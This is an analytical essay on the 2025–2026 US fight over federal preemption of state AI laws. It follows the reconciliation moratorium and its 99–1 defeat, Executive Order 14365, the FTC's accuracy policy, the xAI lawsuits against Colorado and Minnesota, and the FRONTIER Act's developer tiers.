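The first version of the ban appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) of May 11. It covered any state or local law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that before the floor vote, Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. The interstate commerce limit probably made little difference, since companies sell nearly all commercial software across state lines. The House passed the bill containing the ban on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

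The definitions were broad. The House-passed text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. A landlord's formula for scoring tenants would count, even if nobody would normally call it AI.

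The main exceptions were for laws that make AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treat AI the same as other technology doing a comparable job. So a state could presumably still apply its ordinary ban on hiring discrimination to an employer that used software, but it could not enforce a law requiring audits of hiring software. Even the discrimination ban's survival is uncertain, because the drafters joined the exceptions with "and". Read literally, a law had to satisfy all of them, and state discrimination laws would fail because their main purpose is not to help companies deploy AI.

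The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), written by opponents of the ban, lists rules that states could no longer have enforced, including those on biased algorithms in hiring and housing, deepfakes in political campaigns, and automated decisions in health care and insurance. Cities would have lost authority too. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) discusses Portland, Oregon, which restricts private companies' use of facial recognition in places open to the public.

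No state yet had a law written specifically for the companies building the most capable models, so the ban would mostly have stopped states from regulating how other people use AI.

### Why the ban became a condition on broadband money

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because that was the only realistic way to pass it without Democratic votes. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can pass a bill on taxes and spending by a simple majority, with no filibuster. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats.

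In exchange, the bill has to stick to the budget. The Center for American Progress explains that the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to another policy aim. Any senator can object to such a provision. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on procedure, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Senators do enforce the rule. During the same session as the AI vote, 56 senators voted to save an amendment on Medicaid funding, but it still failed, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

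A ban on enforcing state laws does not by itself spend or raise money, so it was clearly at risk. Fortune (2025) reported that even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who argued for federal control because "AI doesn't understand state borders", was unsure that the House version would get through.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the problem by making the ban a condition of a federal grant. The grant program, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), pays states to extend high-speed internet. Roll Call (2025) reported that the text his committee released on June 5 added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and required states to pause their AI rules to be eligible. The sponsors later renamed the ban a "temporary pause", and the parliamentarian let a version of it stay in the bill. The funding condition also had a constitutional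 advantage, because Congress has much more freedom to attach conditions to money than to order states not to legislate.

Senators then disagreed over how much money states could lose. Republicans on the committee wrote that the condition applied only to states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text put all $42 billion of BEAD funding at risk (Senate Commerce Committee, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*, 2025). Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Axios (2025) that the administration could rescind grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause. Cruz was still denying this on the last day of debate (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025).

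The final text, printed in the Congressional Record, supports part of each claim. A state that took none of the new money would not have had to pause any AI law. But if a state took some of it and then enforced a barred law, the Commerce Department could have withdrawn "grant funds awarded" to it, and the drafters did not limit this to the new funds.

Neither reading is good for the proposal. If only the new money was at stake, the offer was small. After the $25 million that the sponsors set aside for negotiating purchasing contracts, the rest comes to about $9.5 million for each of the 50 states. California could easily have declined that and kept its laws, and the patchwork would have survived. If the full $42 billion was at stake, few states could have afforded to refuse, but then it was misleading to call the pause voluntary. States might also have sued, since the Supreme Court ruled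 in 2012 that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid money to make them expand that program. (BEAD is far smaller than Medicaid, so such a suit could well have failed.)

### How both sides used China

Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee made their case in *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, which said that the United States "must beat China in the AI race" and was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance" unless Congress acted quickly. They warned of European-style regulation arriving through conflicting state laws, but named no state law that had slowed an American developer. They also objected to letting one state in effect write AI policy for the other 49, a federalism argument that does not depend on competition with China.

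Newser reported that after the ban failed, Cruz listed China, California governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader among those who had "hated the moratorium". He did not mention the Republican governors and state legislators who had also opposed it.

Democrats cited China too. Cantwell called the same bill "a massive giveaway to China" when she attacked its sale of radio spectrum that the military uses. Ron Wyden of Oregon told the Senate that ending support for wind and solar power would be "a surrender to China on clean energy manufacturing". Senators could use the rivalry to argue for such different policies that agreeing China was a threat didn't commit anyone to a position on state AI laws.

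### The opponents and their grounds

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, reportedly liked the idea but wanted a shorter period.

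Inside Privacy reported that 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the ban. Cantwell's list of opponents also included the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Teamsters union, the national association of insurance commissioners, and Anthropic, a frontier developer. These groups agree on little else and opposed the ban for different reasons.

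Axios reported that some Republicans thought their own states already had valuable AI laws, and that some disliked the risk to popular broadband grants. Cruz had tied the ban to those grants to satisfy the Byrd Rule, and that gave senators from rural states a reason to oppose it that had nothing to do with AI.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a more fundamental objection. Her state had recently passed a law protecting artists from unauthorized AI imitations of their voices and images. According to the National Law Review, she argued that states could not suspend such protections while they waited for a federal law.

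Hung develops the same point. When Congress shielded websites from varying state rules in 1996, it had a recognizable federal policy to replace them, and in aviation it gave a federal agency a clear mandate. Section 43201(c) would have stopped state regulation without naming any agency to regulate instead. The ban would therefore have taken authority from the states without really moving it to the federal government, and nobody would have exercised much of it for ten years or until Congress passed a law.

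Fortune found that members of Congress had introduced scores of AI bills but that few had advanced, the exception being a bill against publishing intimate images without consent. That record weakens any argument by the ban's supporters that Congress would have legislated once the states were out of the way. The ban could even have made a federal law less likely, because the prospect of fifty sets of state rules gives companies a strong reason to accept one national set, and the ban would have removed it.

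### The compromise and the vote

On June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a new version that shortened the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing several kinds of law, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal as an improvement that met Blackburn's specific concerns.

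But the exemption protected such laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A coalition of more than 130 organizations, including child-safety advocates, objected that states would now have to prove their laws met this test. Their statement is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt, and expected much litigation over the burden test.

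The wording mostly supports the critics. The exemption covered "generally applicable" laws, and a state law on AI chatbots that talk to children applies only to AI, so it might not have qualified. The five-year compromise also lacked the House bill's exception for criminal penalties, so a state that had made it a crime to generate sexual images of children with AI would have had a clearer defense under the House's ten-year ban.

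Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and Cruz, who had already brought it to the floor, withdrew it. Blackburn then offered an amendment to delete the whole section, joined by Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican Susan Collins of Maine. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, with Cruz voting to delete his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted against it.

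That margin exaggerates the opposition. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus were against the ban, Blackburn and Collins needed only two more Republicans for a majority. Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and the ban was sure to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. Probably far fewer than 99 senators would have opposed a ban with a real chance of passing, though the exact number is unknown. Still, even with backing from the White House's advisers and the largest technology companies, the race argument did not keep enough Republicans united to pass the ban, though they passed the rest of the bill 51–50 a few hours later.

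### The second attempt, in the defense bill

The states kept their authority to regulate AI, and California used it in September 2025 to enact SB 53, its law on frontier developers. The House's ban would have made that law unenforceable until 2035.

By November 17, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering another attempt, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump endorsed the idea the next day in the post where he warned of China catching up. The defense bill was almost certain to pass, and because it is exempt from the Byrd Rule, the sponsors could override state law directly instead of tying the ban to broadband funding. Using a defense bill also suited the claim that state AI laws were a security problem.

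But the defense bill can be filibustered, so preemption now needed some Democratic votes in the Senate, and its sponsors had no agreed federal standard to offer in return. Several House Republicans also opposed it. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders would look for another bill to attach preemption to. They most likely lacked the votes and did not want to endanger the defense bill. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later that month.

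Both attempts to pass the ban failed, but under different constraints. In July, the sponsors needed only a simple majority but had to write the ban as a spending measure. That restriction didn't apply in December, but they needed Democratic votes. A bill with substantive federal rules might have won over some Democrats, but the sponsors didn't produce one for either attempt.

### Which premises the opponents denied

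Few leading opponents disputed the first two premises of the race argument, that the American lead matters and that the country could lose it. Cantwell, for example, said after the vote that Congress could now write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

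Opponents of the ban mostly denied premise 4, that moving authority removes the delay without unacceptable harm. Blackburn and the child-safety groups objected that nobody would be able to enforce certain protections for years. That objection would lose most of its force if Congress first passed equivalent federal protections, which is one reason to treat the July vote as weak evidence about later bills, such as the three-year freeze that members of Congress proposed in 2026. State legislators and attorneys general have a more durable objection, since even a good federal law can take away their power to act on new problems.

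Many opponents also denied premise 3, that the disputed rules slow the country enough to matter, though rarely in those terms. Cantwell, for example, wanted states to be free to fight robocalls and deepfakes and to make self-driving cars safe. A state law on robocalls seems unlikely to delay the next frontier model. Supporters of the ban can reasonably reply that countries also compete in how widely they use AI, and that rules on hiring software or insurance decisions could slow adoption. But competing on adoption is different from competing to build the best model, and the committee's Republicans offered no evidence that state laws were setting the United States back in either. A ban limited to state laws on frontier developers would have fitted their argument much better and given artists, insurance commissioners and most child-safety groups little reason to fight it.

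## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, about a week after House Republicans gave up on adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill. Because Congress hadn't displaced those laws, he told federal agencies to act against them with their existing powers, mainly lawsuits, grants and consumer protection law. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote, without naming China, that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

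Trump complained that fifty state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for startups; that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some regulate beyond their borders. He made it national policy to sustain American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and assigned the following tasks.

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
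|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any the task force should look at | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Deny states with listed laws part of their broadband money, as far as federal law allows | March 11, 2026 |
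| 5(b) | All agencies | Decide whether other discretionary grants can depend on a state not passing, or not enforcing, such laws | None |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter models' "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
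| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a bill that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

The Justice Department created the task force in a memo of January 9, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

It is unclear whether Commerce published its list on time. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the list came out on time, on March 11, and named Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53. But the wiki also misdates the FTC's July statement to March, so its report needs confirmation from a Commerce document. This matters because the broadband penalty applies only to states with listed laws, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication.

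Trump required Commerce to list, at a minimum, state laws that make models alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce could identify both kinds without finding that any law had delayed a model. The third premise of the race argument, that the disputed rules slow the country enough to matter, could therefore still lack evidence after Commerce publishes the list.

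The exceptions in Section 8 apply only to the bill that the advisers were to draft, which became the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. They protect state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and Commerce could still list one.

### The Commerce Clause after the pork case

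Trump suggested two main grounds for the lawsuits. One was that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, which is hard to argue when there are so few federal AI regulations. The other was that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, so it would be very useful to a president whose preemption bill has failed.

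The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that California was in effect writing the rules for a national industry, which is the usual complaint about its AI laws. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects outside the state. The producers also lost, by a narrower vote, under an older balancing test called *Pike*, under which courts strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

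State AI laws generally treat local and out-of-state companies alike, so after *Ross* a challenger probably has to rely on *Pike* or show that a state directly regulates business conducted entirely elsewhere. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which Elon Musk's AI company filed against Colorado, makes both arguments. xAI says that it has no offices in Colorado and that the state's law would apply wherever an AI system affects a single Colorado resident. But it also says it does business in Colorado and has many users there, which makes it hard to call the regulated conduct entirely out of state.

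AI companies have one argument that the pork producers lacked, because a developer trains a frontier model once for everybody, while a farmer can keep the pigs bound for California in a separate barn. The argument is fair for rules on training. It is weaker for rules on disclosure, or on how an employer in Denver uses a model, because companies can follow those in one state without retraining the model.

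Courts sometimes strike down state laws because of foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma, because Congress had given the president control over sanctions on that country. In 2003 it blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance that conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments. But those state laws interfered with a federal statute or international agreements, and no comparable statute or agreement covers AI competition with China. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also held that a president's memorandum could not by itself make Texas courts comply with an international ruling. Competition with China would probably do little to support a preemption claim unless it became part of a federal law.

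### Conditions on broadband money

The broadband penalty applies to "non-deployment funds", the part of the BEAD program's money that does not pay for building networks. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clearly stated, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. Trump anticipated the objection that AI laws are unrelated to the purpose of broadband grants, and told Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. The link is weak, since a Colorado rule on hiring software has little to do with whether rural homes get broadband.

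The bigger problem is that the spending power belongs to Congress, and an agency can add only the conditions that a statute permits. Under *Youngstown*, the Senate's 99–1 vote against a similar condition five months earlier could count against the president. His lawyers could reply that the Senate rejected one particular provision and didn't change the discretion Commerce already had under the BEAD statute. That is a reasonable argument, but they would still have to find a clause in the statute that allows the condition. Trump limited the penalty to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a court might find that the law doesn't allow the penalty at all.

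For the other grants, agencies can consider funding a state that keeps its AI law on the books if it signs a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the money lasts. A governor who thinks the condition is illegal can sue, but the state may have to do without the money in the meantime. The threat can therefore change a state's decision even if the state would eventually win in court.

### The FTC's theory that obeying a state law can be deceptive

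The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months. It released its proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 1, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president firmer control of the agency. According to the FTC, the vote was 2–0, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of expanding America's "global dominance in artificial intelligence".

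The argument relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it, it goes like this:

1. AI companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what the user asks.
2. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those customers and violates Section 5.
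3. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it.

The FTC's main example is Colorado. A developer may adjust a model's answers to reduce its risk of being liable when customers use the model in a discriminatory way. In the FTC's view, a developer that does this without telling users can't defend itself by pointing to the state law.

The problem with step 3 is that the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by prominently telling users what its system aims to do. Unlike the avocado seller, a developer could then presumably comply with both federal and state law by adjusting its model to satisfy Colorado and saying so clearly. Arnold & Porter points out that the FTC could instead argue more broadly that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5 because they encourage changes that companies would struggle to disclose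 fully. But many state consumer protection laws resemble Section 5, and TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) quotes a federal court in Texas that described the FTC Act's "cooperative relationship with state laws". This makes it difficult to infer that the Act has an unstated purpose of displacing state rules.

Step 1 is also disputable, because users already expect some steering. The FTC does not object when companies block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*.

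EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed by a privacy group on the last day for comments, objects that only Congress, not a policy statement, can preempt state AI laws. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the FTC's claim that Section 5, an act of Congress, already overrides some of them. EPIC's other main objection, which is stronger, is that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a company that follows a state discrimination law isn't misleading them. EPIC adds that discrimination can itself violate Section 5. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of harming customers, especially Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, through facial recognition that it had failed to test for accuracy.

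Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, also thinks the FTC makes no meaningful case for preemption. Ferguson himself has criticized this way of making policy. TechFreedom quotes him as saying that agencies go too far when they announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

Even a final statement wouldn't bind a court, but it could influence companies. A developer might face an FTC investigation if it adjusts its model for Colorado, or a state investigation if it doesn't. Arnold & Porter expects considerable uncertainty until a court tests the theory. The firm also thinks companies might raise First Amendment objections to the FTC's own policy, since terms like "objectivity" give officials wide discretion over which answers are acceptable.

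### Colorado

Colorado was the obvious first target because it was the only state Trump named in the order. Its law, SB 24-205, required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers also had to disclose the risks to customers, the public and the state attorney general. A violation could cost $20,000.

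xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It made six constitutional claims, which concerned free speech, vagueness and equal protection as well as commerce.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. Colorado did not object, and the judge agreed the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

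The department publicly presented the case partly as a matter of national competition. Brett Shumate, who runs its Civil Division, said that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation, and that laws like Colorado's threatened "national and economic security" (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the Civil Rights Division, said in the same release that it was illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

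The legal claim follows Dhillon's argument. The department alleged that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that to avoid liability for unintended disparities, companies would have to monitor results by race and sex and adjust their systems to even them out, which would itself be discrimination. The department also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It did not bring the Commerce Clause claim that Trump had suggested in the order.

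Choosing equal protection had a procedural advantage. The judge noted that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. No similar right exists for cases about the AI race.

The choice also means that winning would do little to establish the argument about the AI race with China. If the department is right, Colorado's law is unconstitutional whether or not it slows American developers or China has an AI industry. The ruling would not affect a state law that delayed every new model by six months but didn't mention race or sex. The department's theory could, however, apply well beyond AI. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, federal law has made employers liable for some unintended disparities in hiring, and an employer could raise much the same objection to that liability.

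### The pause and the replacement law

On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that all sides had agreed to. Weiser may not enforce the law or even open an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law, so the pause has no fixed end. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the pause as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the judge's wording on the docket isn't limited to xAI and seems to cover every company.

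The pause also covers any law that Colorado passed in the same session to replace or amend SB 24-205. The legislature soon passed one, SB 26-189, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) says the new law dramatically narrows the old one and adopts a lighter framework based on disclosure. The FTC nonetheless suggested in July that federal law might preempt this version too, because a developer could still be liable for discrimination by its customers.

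As of November 16, the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on the merits. The only entry since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

The federal government probably deserves only part of the credit for the repeal, because Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law long before Trump signed the order. As xAI itself recounts, Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 with "reservations", and within weeks he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor announced that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic", and a special session postponed it to June 30, 2026. When xAI sued, legislators had not yet introduced a bill to amend the law that session, and five weeks later they had replaced it. But by spring they also faced the June date and the end of their session in mid-May, either of which could have forced a deal. The lawsuit probably hastened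 the change and may have made it larger, though a good part of it would likely have happened anyway.

Colorado's experience also gives some support to critics of state regulation. When Polis signed the law, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation, and the state's attorney general came to think the law needed fixing. But the legislature that wrote the law replaced it before it took effect and kept its authority over AI.

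### Minnesota

Minnesota's dispute is about a much narrower law. In May 2026 the state banned AI "nudification", or turning a real person's picture into a sexual image. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one vote against. Companies can face penalties of up to $500,000, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and claimed only that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same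 day.

On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis issued a one-sentence order, without giving reasons, that blocked the law while the appeal continues. Courts usually consider the likely outcome of a case before granting such an order, so the judges may well have seen some merit in xAI's speech claim. But that claim did not involve preemption or the executive order, so the ruling doesn't bear on whether either could displace the law.

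The case also shows how little the order's child-safety exception protects, because the exception limits only the administration's proposed bill and so gives Minnesota no defense in court. Minnesota says it adopted the ban to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from AI products such as xAI's Grok Imagine, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*. xAI says its product has rigorous protections against sexualized images of real people.

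### What the president achieved without a statute

No court is known to have accepted that the executive order, or the FTC's reading of Section 5, displaces a state AI law. The only court order that has stopped a state from enforcing its law over the state's objection is the one in Minnesota, which was issued without explanation. Colorado agreed to the pause in enforcement of its law.

Most of the order is lawful as an instruction to federal agencies. A president can tell the Justice Department which constitutional violations to pursue and can ask Congress for a bill. His legal position is weaker when he tells the Commerce Department to withhold money that Congress appropriated for broadband, and weaker still if an agency claims that its own policy overrides a state statute. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not issue a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after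 the agency had decided it had no authority to impose such rules itself. To override state AI laws, the FCC would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models.

The administration could also try to stop a bill before it became law. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah's legislators a letter opposing HB 286, a bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia that would have required developers of frontier models to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The letter had no legal force, but the bill failed. Utah's Republican leaders had political reasons not to defy a Republican president, and the order had already threatened states with lawsuits and lost grants. Still, one failed bill is weak evidence of federal influence, since EPIC estimates that more than 80 percent of AI bills fail.

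The threats don't appear to have stopped state legislators from introducing AI bills. By EPIC's count, they introduced about 1,400 in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. Minnesota passed its ban almost unanimously five months after the order. The pressure seems to have worked best where state leaders already had doubts, as in Colorado, or belonged to the president's party, as in Utah.

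This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for the single national standard that Trump asked for. A company operating in Colorado now has to consider a replacement law that the state can't currently enforce, an FTC theory that no court has tested, and a lawsuit with no date for a decision. This combination is arguably harder to plan around than the old law. The pressure is also easy to undo, because a later president can revoke the order and Colorado's legislature can pass a stricter law again.

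## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

In July 2026 six House members, three from each party, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state laws on the companies building the most capable AI models. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would replace those laws with federal rules. It would also leave in place most state laws on how people use AI, such as those on hiring software and deepfakes.

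### State laws on frontier developers

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish plans for managing severe risks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

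These laws don't amount to much of a patchwork yet. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too, and it can probably use one thorough safety plan in all three states. The patchwork complaint is stronger as a prediction. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill failed after the White House opposed it, plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). At the same event, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, worried that states would define AI products differently. That would be worse than having different deadlines, because a company can always meet the earlier deadline, but differing definitions may leave it unsure which laws apply to it.

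### The March framework and the June draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that grew out of Trump's December order. It sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Schruers welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

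A bill still needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the wording of the 2025 moratorium, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who became the bill's first Democratic sponsor. She wrote that the hacking ability of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had motivated her. She did not give China's progress as her reason.

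On June 4 the two released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. CAISI would have overseen them, with $300 million over three years. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. Both the freeze on state laws and the audit and disclosure duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

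That joint deadline was sensible, because neither side could have kept its half of the bargain without renewing the other's. It didn't satisfy the 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, who warned on June 16 that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

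Haworth made that comment in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws such as Illinois'. But Trahan's office said that the federal government would take over the frontier safety laws of all three states, and that the freeze would also cover a California law on disclosing training data, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's office is probably right, since it helped write the draft.

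The sponsors then split most of the draft into 11 smaller bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed preemption to three subjects but removed its three-year limit. Keith reports that Fiefia, speaking on December 1, still objected to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which would bind states on those three subjects until Congress changed the law.

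### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

In the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on a company's finances over the preceding 36 months:

- A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
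- A *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that spends $20 billion on research but sells almost nothing stays in the lowest tier, however capable its models are. This seems like a mistake, since a laboratory like that could be using very dangerous models internally.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write minimum standards for safety plans, license outside verifiers and receive incident reports. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the act to cover them.

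The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could do little to insulate the office from the president, but a confirmation vote would have given senators a say in who holds it.

### One developer's duties

Suppose the act has been in force for several years when Alder, an imaginary company, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months Alder has earned $20 million and spent $400 million, which puts it in the lowest tier. By the day it releases the model, Alder must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions, and any assessments of catastrophic risk done under Alder's safety plan. Developers in this tier don't need a safety plan, so the report may contain no assessments. Alder must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone has stolen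 the model's weights. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, Alder must also alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

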